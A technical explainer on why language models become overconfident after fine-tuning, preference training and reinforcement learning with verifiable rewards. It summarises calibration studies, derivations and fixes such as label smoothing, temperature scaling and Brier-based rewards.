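| Tuned, answer in the user's message | 0.190 | 0.429 | 0.240 |

Models assigned more confidence to the same answer when it appeared in the assistant's turn than in the user's message, by an average of 16 percentage points for P(True) and 27 for phrases. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias. Only one option can be right, so a model's confidence in the four options should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the average total was between 198% and 315% with the answers in the assistant's turn, and between 135% and 243% with them in the user's message.

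Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, would predict the opposite. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model implicitly treats whatever appears in its own turn as reliable, because it would have given a different answer if it had been unsure. However, the test doesn't completely isolate the effect of ownership. When they asked for percentages and phrases, they also changed "your answer" to "the answer" in the question, and most of the answers in the assistant's turn were not ones the model would have chosen.

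The bias extends beyond lists of options. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found it on GSM8K, on TruthfulQA and on MMLU questions without options, where the average difference in ECE ranged from 0.06 to 0.18. It also appeared in GPT-5.2, a commercial model, with differences of 0.08 to 0.11. Its size varies widely between models. For P(True) on MMLU, the difference in ECE was 0.25 for Gemma 3 4B and 0.002 for Qwen3 4B.

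The result suggests a simple fix, in which the user puts the question and the model's answer into a new user message and asks how likely the answer is to be correct. This takes an extra request but no retraining. If the model replies with a percentage or a phrase, the user doesn't need access to token probabilities either. The fix doesn't repair the probabilities behind the original answer.

It is less clear how much the fix improves the model's judgment. When three-quarters of the proposed answers are wrong and the model is overconfident, almost anything that lowers its confidence will reduce ECE. The Brier score is a better check. Always replying "25%" would score 0.188 in this test. With the answer in the user's message, tuned models averaged 0.208 for P(True), 0.352 for percentages and 0.181 for phrases, so only phrases beat the constant reply, and only slightly. Some models did much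 better than average, with both Qwen3 models scoring about 0.06 with phrases.

### Why the 2023 and 2026 results differ

In the 2026 tests, tuned models did worst when they had to state a percentage. But an influential earlier study, *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), tested five chat models on factual questions and found that stated confidence was usually better calibrated than the models' own probabilities. The table gives the study's ECE results on SciQ, a set of science exam questions. In the last column, the model listed four guesses with a probability for each, and the researchers scored the guess it rated most likely.

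| Model | Model's own probability | One guess with stated confidence | Four guesses with stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| Claude 1 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
| Claude 2 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 |

A single guess helped little on SciQ, and both Claude models did worse. Most of the improvement came from making the model consider alternatives. On TriviaQA, a single guess was enough to reduce the error for all five models, from 0.078 to 0.024 for GPT-4. On TruthfulQA, stated confidence remained poor even with four guesses, with errors of about 0.2 to 0.37.

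The studies differ most in which answers the models had to judge. Tian and colleagues asked for confidence in the answer the model had given, whereas Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about every option. Suppose a model always states 80% confidence, and 80% of its own answers are right. Its ECE would be 0 in the 2023 test. In the 2026 test, only 25% of the proposed answers are right, so its ECE would be 0.55. A model can therefore have a high error in the 2026 test and still be well calibrated on the answers users normally see.

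The studies also measured the models' own probabilities differently. Most companies didn't provide token probabilities in 2023, so Tian and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and used the share that matched the most common one. For the Claude models, they kept the default setting, which samples only from the most likely tokens that together make up 70% of the probability. This makes the answers agree more often, so the models look more confident. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues could read the exact probabilities of the letters.

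The two studies' numbers aren't directly comparable, because Tian and colleagues describe their ECE as an average of squared gaps. The studies also have no models in common, which may explain some of the disagreement. Stated confidence was less reliable for Llama 2, the only open model in the 2023 study, and all six models in the 2026 table are open.

Stated confidence can also be badly miscalibrated when a model judges only its own answers. Scale, which supplies training data and runs model leaderboards, asked several OpenAI models for a confidence score with each answer to Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test. The December 2024 version of o1 stated an average confidence of 93% and got 8% of the questions right. The later o3 stated an average of 55% and got 20% right. A model that states about the same confidence on every test can look well calibrated on trivia but severely overconfident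 on questions this hard.

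## Why do example-based and preference-based training make models overconfident?

SFT and preference training can both raise a model's confidence by more than they raise its accuracy. SFT uses a fairly small set of example answers, and the confidence the model learns from them carries over to questions unlike any in the set. Preference training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that depends on its reward, which can make a calibrated model overconfident even when the reward is unrelated to which answer is right.

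### Fine-tuning on a small set of answers

SFT uses the same log loss as pretraining. At each position, the target is the one token that comes next in the example answer. The slope of the loss with respect to the logit $z_i$ of token $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i - t_i$$

where $t_i$ is 1 for the target token and 0 for all others. Each training step therefore raises the target's logit and lowers the rest, and the push stops only when the target has a probability of 1.

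Having one target token per position can't alone explain the overconfidence, because pretraining has that too. Pretraining data is so large that similar passages often recur with different continuations, so the model learns probabilities that match how often each continuation occurs. An SFT set is much smaller, most of its questions come with only one answer, and developers often train on it more than once. With few competing answers in the data, the model can keep lowering its training loss by moving the target tokens' probabilities toward 1.

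How much harm this does depends on how far the test questions differ from the tuning data. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, treat the two as separate distributions and borrow a bound that another team proved in 2024:

$$\text{error on new questions} \;\le\; \text{error on tuning data} + \frac{d}{\sigma_{\min}} + \text{other terms}$$

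Here $d$ is the number of features that reach the model's final layer, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is small when those features largely repeat each other. For two standardized features with correlation $r$, $\sigma_{\min}$ is $1 - r$, so the middle term is 2 when they are uncorrelated and 20 when the correlation is 0.9. Earlier studies found that fine-tuning makes a model's features less diverse, which would raise the bound.

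This account is plausible, but the theorem behind it doesn't prove much. A higher upper bound on the error doesn't mean the error itself increases, and the theorem assumes that every pair of features follows a two-dimensional normal distribution.

A follow-up study gives more direct evidence that confidence can rise on unfamiliar questions. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, tuned three base models on instruction data and tested them on multiple-choice questions in many languages, including some that the tuning data was unlikely to contain. The questions came from GlobalMMLU, which covers 42 languages with four options per question, and MMLU-ProX, which covers 29 with up to ten. The table shows ECE before and after tuning on the OpenHermes data set. The last column is for tuning with label smoothing,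 which the next part explains.

| Model | Test | Base | SFT | SFT with label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | GlobalMMLU | 0.051 | 0.317 | 0.044 |
| Gemma 2 2B | MMLU-ProX | 0.040 | 0.171 | 0.087 |
| Mistral 7B | GlobalMMLU | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.043 |
| Mistral 7B | MMLU-ProX | 0.150 | 0.132 | 0.113 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GlobalMMLU | 0.023 | 0.071 | 0.032 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU-ProX | 0.143 | 0.159 | 0.153 |

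In Yoruba, a language absent from the tuning data, tuning raised confidence but left accuracy unchanged, as the shift account predicts.

The size of the effect is less consistent, as SFT can make a model badly overconfident but often worsens calibration only modestly. Only Gemma 2 2B became much less calibrated, and Mistral 7B's calibration error on MMLU-ProX fell. The data also mattered, since tuning on a different dataset, Tulu 3, left Gemma's error on GlobalMMLU at 0.185 instead of 0.317. The small change in Mistral 7B is consistent with the comparison by Nakkiran and colleagues, in which an SFT version of the model was much better calibrated than the DPO version.

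### How label smoothing counters the effect

Label smoothing changes the targets. Instead of 1 for the example's token and 0 for the rest, it uses

$$t_i = \begin{cases} 1 - s + s/K & \text{for the example's token} \\ s/K & \text{for every other token} \end{cases}$$

where $K$ is the size of the vocabulary and $s$ is the smoothing rate, usually 0.1. The slope of the loss is still $p_i - t_i$, so the push on the example's token reverses once its probability passes about 0.9. Without smoothing, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the target's logit and the others grows, however large the gap already is. With $s = 0.1$ and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the best gap is about 14. Huang and colleagues show that smoothing amounts to a penalty on the average gap between the largest logit and the others.

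They tuned Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B on three data sets, with and without smoothing, and tested the tuned models on the English MMLU. Smoothing lowered ECE in all nine comparisons. With Tulu 3 data, it cut ECE from 0.050 to 0.012 for Llama 3 8B and from 0.341 to 0.020 for Gemma 2 2B. Accuracy never changed by more than about one percentage point.

It isn't obvious why smoothing works so well on these tests. Smoothing spreads the spare 10% over the whole vocabulary, so each wrong letter gets a target of less than one in a million. If a model matched these targets exactly, rescaling the probabilities of A, B, C and D to add up to 1 would still give the chosen letter a confidence above 0.99999. The improvement must therefore come from the way smoothing restrains logits throughout training, not from capping the answer's probability at 0.9.

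Label smoothing also means that the best prediction is no longer a token's true frequency, as it is under ordinary log loss. With a smoothing rate of 0.1, a token whose true frequency is 0.99 has a best prediction of about 0.89. The rate is set in advance, regardless of how overconfident the model is, so a rate that suits one model may be wrong for another.

Huang and colleagues found that smoothing helped Llama 3 much less at 1 and 3 billion parameters than at 8 billion. They prove that when a model has a small hidden layer and a large vocabulary, its entropy can't fall below a certain level, and argue that such models have less overconfidence for smoothing to remove. Gemma 2 2B doesn't fit this pattern, since it has a small hidden layer and a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens but was the most overconfident of the three models on MMLU. Huang and colleagues attribute this to Gemma 2's cap on logits,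 but a cap makes logits smaller, which by their theorem raises the minimum entropy.

### What a reward does to a calibrated probability

In RLHF, the model learns to write answers with a high reward. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, because a model that chases reward alone can end up writing odd text that happens to score well. The starting model is typically the SFT version. For a given question, training maximizes

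$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting model's probability for answer $y$, $\pi(y)$ is the new probability, $r(y)$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The second sum is the KL divergence between the new model and the old one.

To find the best $\pi$, define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

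Rearranging gives $r(y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \beta \ln Z$. Putting this into the objective leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. So the optimal model multiplies each old probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales.

Suppose that, on a set of questions, the starting model gives one answer a probability of 0.70 and another 0.30, and the first is right 70% of the time. The model is calibrated on these questions. If the reward model always scores the first answer 1 point higher, perhaps because it sounds more like a textbook, then with $\beta = 0.5$ the odds in favour of that answer rise from 2.33 to 2.33 × e² = 17.2. Its probability becomes 0.945, although it is still right only 70% of the time.

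| β | Probability of first answer | How often it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.700 | 70% |
| 2 | 0.794 | 70% |
| 1 | 0.864 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.945 | 70% |
| 0.1 | above 0.9999 | 70% |

If the reward model scored the correct answer highest on each question, accuracy would rise along with confidence. In this example it doesn't, so all the extra confidence is unjustified. Real training tends to stop before the optimum, so the formula predicts the direction of the change better than its size.

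The formula applies to whole answers, but it also determines the token probabilities. It multiplies each candidate token's old probability by the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the answers that the starting model would write after that token. The probability of an opening word like "The" may barely change if the word leads to good and bad answers alike, while the probability of a token that decides between those answers changes a lot.

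DPO aims for the same optimum without a separate reward model. It treats $\beta \ln(\pi/\pi_0)$ as the reward and adjusts the model so that preferred answers get a higher reward than rejected ones.

### When one temperature can undo the change

Suppose the reward rises in a straight line with the starting model's log-probability, so that $r(y) = a \ln \pi_0(y) + b$. The formula then becomes

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{\,1 + a/\beta}$$

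This has the same effect as applying a temperature of $T = \beta/(\beta + a)$ to the original distribution. For a one-token answer, applying a temperature of $1/T$ to the new probabilities recovers the original ones. For longer answers, the match is only approximate because software applies temperature to each token separately, not to the whole answer.

In the example above, a gap of 1 point corresponds to $a = 1.18$, and a temperature of 3.36 restores the original probabilities. The table shows the effect of this temperature on other questions, with $\beta = 0.5$ in every row.

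| First answer before training | Reward gap in its favour | After training | After a temperature of 3.36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.945 | 0.700 |
| 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.796 | 0.600 |
| 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.917 | 0.672 |
| 0.70 | −1.00 | 0.240 | 0.415 |

The first two rows follow the straight line, and the same temperature corrects both. In the third row, the reward gap is larger than expected from the starting probabilities, so that temperature leaves the model overconfident. In the last row, the reward has reversed the ranking of the answers, and no temperature can restore it because temperature doesn't change rankings.

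A temperature that works on one set of questions may therefore fail on another, even for the same model. How much it reduces overconfidence depends on how closely the rewards track the probabilities the model already assigned.

### Preference collapse

A reward model can describe human preferences perfectly and still produce an overconfident language model. Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers, with a loss that is lowest when the difference between two rewards equals the logarithm of the odds that people prefer the first answer. If 70% of people prefer it, the odds are 7 to 3 and the reward gap is 0.85. Putting this gap into the formula gives

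$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_0(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_2)} \times \left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If the starting model gives the two answers equal probability and $\beta = 1$, the new model gives the first one 0.70, which matches the share of people who prefer it. With $\beta = 0.5$ it gives 0.845, and with $\beta = 0.1$ it gives 0.9998. Researchers call it preference collapse when a model puts more probability on the favoured answer than the share of people who favour it.

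Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, argue that this habit spreads to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not it is correct. They tested four open models, three trained with DPO and one, Vicuna 7B, with RLHF. The test had 2,000 questions from MMLU, a medical exam set and a set of elementary science questions. They then compared several repairs:

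| Model | ECE after preference training | With one temperature | With label smoothing | With further fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Tulu | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.190 | 0.024 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.122 | 0.038 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.101 | 0.054 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.187 | 0.065 |

A single temperature removed between 42% and 60% of the error. This is roughly what we'd expect if rewards partly track the starting probabilities, although some of the remaining error may predate preference training. Label smoothing did little for three of the four models, even though it worked well when Huang and colleagues used it during SFT.

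The most effective fix was a round of fine-tuning on 3,000 questions from the same sources, with ordinary log loss on the letter of the right answer. Although SFT can cause overconfidence, it probably reduced it here because the tuning questions closely resembled the test questions, so log loss penalized the same kind of confident mistakes that the test measures. This supports the view that the shift between tuning data and test questions does more harm than the single target token.

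The repair worked less well on ARC-Challenge, a science test from outside the tuning data, where a single temperature gave slightly lower error than fine-tuning for Llama and Vicuna, and higher error for OLMo and Mistral. A temperature also did better than fine-tuning for all four models on the original test when Xiao and colleagues scored the probabilities of all the options instead of just the top one. Fine-tuning did little harm to the benefits of preference training. When GPT-4 compared the repaired models directly with the originals, it preferred the repaired ones between 46% and 62% of the time.

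Xiao and colleagues also propose that calibration has an accuracy limit, above which a model can't be perfectly calibrated. As evidence, they report that a stronger form of fine-tuning, which also trained on the text of the questions, raised Llama's accuracy from 62% to 83% but left its ECE at 0.090, even with an added penalty on calibration error. However, a model can reach an ECE of zero at any accuracy if its confidence always equals that accuracy, so any such limit must come from the training method. The penalty also has to be combined with training for correct answers. When they trained on the penalty alone, ECE fell almost to zero, but the model got only 25% of four-option questions right, no better than guessing.

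These experiments show that the repairs can work, but they don't isolate preference collapse as the cause of the miscalibration. The four models also aren't representative, because Xiao and colleagues chose notably miscalibrated ones. They left out the official Llama 3.1 8B chat model because its calibration was decent in their tests, although Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.167 for it.

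### Reward models that favour confident wording

Preference training can also change the confidence a model states without changing the probability of the answer. Suppose a model writes an answer followed by a confidence score from 0 to 10, and the reward model gives an extra point to any reply that ends in 9 instead of 3. With $\beta = 0.5$, training multiplies the odds of writing 9 rather than 3 by 7.4, whether the answer is right or wrong.

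In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models favor replies that state high confidence. They took pairs of replies from RewardBench, a collection in which one reply is better than the other, and added a line with a random confidence score, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). The reward models consistently rated the same reply higher when its stated confidence was high than when it was low, even if RewardBench marks that reply as the worse of its pair. A DPO model, which acts as its own reward model, had the same bias.

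The next step in the argument has weaker support. Leng and colleagues compared models before and after training with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, the trained models stated high confidence more often. Leng and colleagues describe this as a loss of calibration, but their results are mixed. For Llama 3 8B, plain PPO lowered the ECE of stated confidence in nine of twelve comparisons. Accuracy usually rose too, which narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy. For Mistral 7B, ECE rose in most of the tests with direct answers, but by less than 0.02.

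Plain PPO gave the bias little chance to act, because its training prompts didn't ask for a confidence score. A better test is a version of PPO in which some prompts did ask for one, scored by the same biased reward model. These are the CommonsenseQA results for Llama 3 8B when it answered without reasoning first:

| Training | ECE of stated confidence | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.208 | 0.59 | 71.8% |
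| Plain PPO | 0.173 | 0.58 | 76.4% |
| PPO with confidence prompts | 0.222 | 0.51 | 77.5% |
| PPO with a retrained reward model (PPO-M) | 0.121 | 0.56 | 77.1% |
| PPO with an adjusted reward (PPO-C) | 0.046 | 0.58 | 77.0% |

In the third row, the model's stated confidence hardly distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. This is good evidence that a biased reward can make stated confidence less reliable when the training prompts ask the model for its confidence.

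The last two rows are repairs. PPO-M first retrains the reward model on replies with confidence scores attached, so that it rewards high confidence on preferred replies and low confidence on rejected ones. PPO-C leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence score, takes the reward $\hat r$ of the remaining text, and compares it with a running average $\bar r$ of recent rewards:

$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)(c - 0.5)$$

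where $c$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If the average is 1.0 and the model states 90% confidence, a reply with a reward of 1.5 gets 1.9, while one with a reward of 0.5 gets only 0.1. Confidence now pays off only when the reply is better than average in the reward model's judgment, which isn't the same as being correct.

Both repairs cut the ECE substantially, but neither raised the AUROC above its level after SFT. On this test, they brought the model's stated confidence closer to its overall accuracy, but did not make that confidence better at separating correct answers from wrong ones.

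Leng and colleagues also adapted PPO-M to DPO. On TruthfulQA, the adapted method reduced the ECE of a Mistral 7B model from 0.291 to 0.104. Ordinary DPO on the same extra data had already reduced it to 0.212, so about two-fifths of the improvement did not depend on the confidence scores. None of these experiments measured the probabilities of the answer tokens, so they can't explain the miscalibration of letter probabilities described in the previous section.

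### What lower entropy means after tuning

In the example with $\beta = 0.5$, training reduces the entropy of the two answers from 0.88 bits to 0.31 bits, although the model has learned nothing about which one is right. Entropy would also have fallen if the model had learned the answer, so we can't tell from the drop alone which happened.

On GlobalMMLU, SFT cut Gemma 2 2B's entropy over the four answer options from 1.79 to 0.95 bits, while accuracy rose only from 32.6% to 37.2%. With label smoothing, Huang and colleagues got almost the same accuracy (37.0%) with an entropy of 1.67 bits and much better calibration. Most of the fall in entropy under plain SFT therefore wasn't needed for the gain in accuracy.

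Open-ended text is harder to judge because there are many good ways to write a story. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (Cheng, Tian and Xu, 2026) argues that tuning both reduces and reorganizes a model's uncertainty. The researchers compared base and tuned versions of Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on mathematics, coding, sentence completion and stories. For each task, they sampled 100 replies to each of 100 prompts at temperature 1. At each step, they sampled from the 100 most likely tokens and computed entropy from those tokens' probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1.

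Entropy per token fell in all 12 comparisons. For Gemma's stories, it fell from 3.0 bits to 1.15. But the total entropy of a story rose by 29%, because the tuned model wrote much longer stories. The published figures imply that the average length rose from 330 tokens to about 1,120. The base model often treated the prompt as a passage to continue briefly, so part of the change comes from the two models doing different tasks.

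Cheng and colleagues base their claim about reorganization on two other results. One is that the correlation between a reply's length and its entropy per token rose in 11 of the 12 comparisons, including from −0.41 to 0.61 for Qwen3 on coding. They interpret this to mean that long replies from tuned models stay informative, while those from base models become repetitive.

High entropy doesn't necessarily mean useful content, though. In Cao and colleagues' study of base models, the samples with the highest entropy were gibberish. A tuned model might also write longer and less predictable replies when a problem confuses it. Gibberish or confusion would produce the same positive correlation, and the study didn't check whether the replies were correct.

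Cheng and colleagues also measured how much the sampled replies vary in meaning, using the distance between them after another model converts them into vectors. They fitted a regression to predict this variety from entropy per token, controlling for length, task and model family. The slope was 0.69 for base models and 2.01 for tuned ones. They conclude that tuned models turn uncertainty into varied meanings almost three times as effectively as base models do.

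Despite their steeper slope, tuned models mostly have less predicted variety than a base model with the same entropy. The same regression gives them a penalty of 0.325 at average entropy. Leaving length aside, their predicted variety exceeds that of base models only when entropy is at least a quarter of a standard deviation above average, and tuned models mostly have below-average entropy. The slopes may also differ only because the two groups cover different entropy ranges. If variety rises quickly at low entropy and then levels off, tuned models would have a steeper slope even if both groups followed the same curve.

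## What does reinforcement learning for reasoning do to the final answer's probability?

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) pushes a model toward certainty, because a reward that depends only on whether the answer is right is highest when the model always gives its most likely answer. Written reasoning separately raises the final answer's probability, because the text before the answer usually contains the conclusion already. The answer token then gets a probability near 1 whether or not the reasoning was sound.

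### Why a right-or-wrong reward favours certainty

RLVR usually gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Take a group of questions that the model can't tell apart, where one answer is right 70% of the time and another is right 30% of the time. If the model gives the first answer with probability $p$, its average reward is

$$0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p$$

Drawing the answers in proportion to how often they are right ($p = 0.7$ for the first) gives an average reward of 0.58, while always giving the first answer gives 0.70. The average reward rises linearly with $p$, so nothing in it stops training from pushing $p$ all the way to 1. The simpler rule in the section on pretraining favoured certainty for the same reason.

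The slope of the reward with respect to the first answer's logit is $0.4\,p(1-p)$. It shrinks from 0.084 at $p = 0.7$ to 0.004 at $p = 0.99$ but stays positive, so training keeps raising $p$. Under log loss, training would stop raising $p$ at 0.7.

Most of the studies below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of responses, and GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides by the standard deviation. If six of eight responses are right, each right one gets a score of 0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. Every token in a response, including the reasoning tokens, gets that response's score. The KL penalty from the previous section would keep the model from becoming completely certain, but developers now often leave it out.

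*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proves that the reward is highest when a model puts all its probability on a single correct response. The proof also shows that any spread over several correct responses gets the same reward, so the reward increases with certainty about the answer but doesn't depend on its wording. This certainty would be harmless if the model learned the right answer to every question. It becomes overconfidence on questions the model can't tell apart, and on new questions that resemble the training set but have different answers.

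### What a Brier term changes

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to state a confidence $q$ after its answer, and subtract a Brier penalty from the reward:

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer is right with probability $p$, the average reward and its slope are

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2, \qquad \frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[R]}{dq} = 2(p - q)$$

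The best confidence to state is therefore $q = p$, which gives an average reward of $p^2$. For the answer that is right 70% of the time, the average reward is 0.49 for stating 0.70, 0.45 for stating 0.90 and 0.40 for stating 1. The second answer gives at most 0.09. The model still does best by always giving the first answer, but now with a stated confidence of 0.70.

Both parts of this reward are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by writing an answer it knows is wrong and stating a confidence of 0. Replacing the Brier penalty with log loss could also reward deliberate errors. An answer with a 30% chance of being right would average −0.31, even with the best stated confidence, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would receive 0. The deliberately wrong answer would score higher on average whenever the best available answer had less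 than about a 65% chance of being right.

Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B with each reward. One training set had 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from two paragraphs. In two-thirds of them, one or both of those paragraphs were missing. The other training set had 15,000 mathematics problems.

| Training and confidence measure | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Maths ECE | Maths AUROC |
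|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR, stated confidence | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| RLVR, average probability of answer tokens | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| Brier reward, stated confidence | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.67 |

The Brier reward lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on either task. It also improved calibration on six datasets outside the HotpotQA training, where the average ECE was 0.21, compared with 0.46 after plain RLVR and 0.40 before training. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same correctness-minus-Brier reward and has the model report its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer.

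The Brier term scores only the confidence the model states. It does not train the model to keep the probability of the answer's own tokens at 0.70, and those probabilities still show near-certainty. After plain RLVR, the answer tokens had an average probability of about 0.99 on both tasks, judging by the accuracies of 63% and 73%. The tiny differences between these probabilities still ranked answers slightly better than the Brier-trained model's stated confidence did on HotpotQA, but barely better than guessing on mathematics.

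### How the answer token copies the reasoning

The probability of an answer to a question is an average over all the chains of reasoning the model might write:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) = \sum_{\text{chains}} P(\text{chain} \mid \text{question}) \times P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question, chain})$$

Suppose 70% of a model's reasoning chains conclude "A" and 30% conclude "B", and the model always copies the conclusion into its final answer. The probability of A given the question is then 0.70. But in any single transcript, the answer token has a probability of about 1, because the model computes it after reading a chain that already states the conclusion. We could estimate the 0.70 only by sampling many responses. RLVR makes the problem worse by moving more of the chains to one conclusion, so that even repeated samples give the same answer.

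Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues tested this account in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*. Before doing any training of their own, they sampled 64 responses with reasoning to each question from three Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The questions came from CommonsenseQA and from a moderation dataset in which the model labels a message "Safe" or "Unsafe". The answer token had a probability above 0.99 in 94.6% to 99.9% of the responses.

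They then replaced the reasoning in a response with reasoning about a different question that had led to a different answer. The models switched to the new answer in 92% to 100% of cases, and still gave it a probability close to 1. This is strong evidence of copying, since the new reasoning wasn't about the question. However, the replacement reasoning always supported a definite answer, so the experiment doesn't show what probability the answer token gets after reasoning that ends in doubt.

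The models already copied conclusions from their reasoning into their final answers before Yaldiz and colleagues trained them, so the RLVR runs didn't create this behavior. Plain RLVR can't remove it either, because almost no sampled response had a moderate answer probability to reinforce, and the reward didn't depend on that probability anyway.

### RLVR compared with supervised fine-tuning

Yaldiz and colleagues next trained the three models on 500 examples of each task, using either SFT on the answer token alone or GRPO with reasoning. They tested each model on its own task and on a related dataset it hadn't trained on. These are the average ECEs for the three sizes, with average accuracy in parentheses:

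| Test | Before training | SFT | GRPO | GRPO with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (trained) | 0.226 (75.0%) | 0.074 (76.3%) | 0.187 (79.8%) | 0.131 (78.4%) |
| OpenBookQA (new) | 0.123 (86.3%) | 0.046 (86.9%) | 0.077 (91.1%) | 0.030 (92.5%) |
| OpenAI Moderation (trained) | 0.193 (79.4%) | 0.042 (86.5%) | 0.113 (88.5%) | 0.076 (88.9%) |
| XSTest (new) | 0.189 (79.8%) | 0.090 (83.0%) | 0.153 (84.6%) | 0.103 (85.4%) |

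GRPO lowered the calibration error slightly, mostly because the models got more answers right while their confidence stayed near 1. SFT gave much better calibration and kept most of that advantage on the new datasets. As in the fine-tuning repair by Xiao and colleagues, the tuning questions closely resembled the test questions, which probably helped. The SFT models also answered without reasoning, so they had no conclusion to copy. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the training method from that of the reasoning.

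The repair changes only how GRPO trains the answer token. Log loss trains the token toward the answer given if the response was right, and toward equal probabilities for all the options if it was wrong. If the model is right 70% of the time and there are five options, the average target for its answer is 0.70 + 0.30/5 = 0.76. With two options it is 0.85, so even a perfectly trained model would be somewhat overconfident. Yaldiz and colleagues accept this overconfidence because a lower target could make the model reason to one answer and then write another.

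Yaldiz and colleagues report a reduction in ECE of up to 9 percentage points, although the largest drop in their main results is 8.4 points. A stronger version of the repair cut the smallest model's ECE on CommonsenseQA from 0.244 to 0.043, but its error on OpenBookQA was nearly double the standard version's. Adding a KL penalty to GRPO lowered the CommonsenseQA figure only to 0.231. The penalty keeps a model close to its starting point, and these models were overconfident from the start. Yaldiz and colleagues used the test set to choose which version of each trained model to report, so all these results may be slightly flattering.

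### Results on competition mathematics

Competition problems make overconfidence easier to see, because models get more of them wrong. Ma, Wen and colleagues found an ECE above 0.3 for every released model they tested on problems from the 2023 and 2024 American Mathematics Competitions. They then trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO. During training, its average confidence on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), calculated from token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

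After RLVR, accuracy over five mathematics tests rose from 49.0% to 60.4%, and average ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.248. A second measure, which covers only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Ma, Wen and colleagues conclude from this second measure that RLVR harms calibration, but the lower ECE suggests that calibration improved.

Neither set of figures is entirely reliable. Expected calibration error (ECE) can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. On the 2024 AIME, accuracy after GRPO was 42.5%, so a confidence of 0.98 implies an ECE of at least 0.555, but the published value is 0.370. The second measure is defined as a part of ECE, so it can't exceed ECE either. The rise in confidence fits the theory, but its effect on calibration error remains uncertain.

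Their own method, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), has the model state a confidence after its answer, and it rewards the two parts separately. The reasoning and answer tokens get the usual right-or-wrong reward. The reward for the confidence tokens depends on how close the stated number is to a target, which is the average of two values: whether this response was right (1 or 0) and the share of right responses in its group. If six of eight responses are right, the target is 0.875 for a right response and 0.375 for a wrong one. The table shows averages over the five tests:

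| Training | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| Plain GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| Correctness and Brier reward | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |

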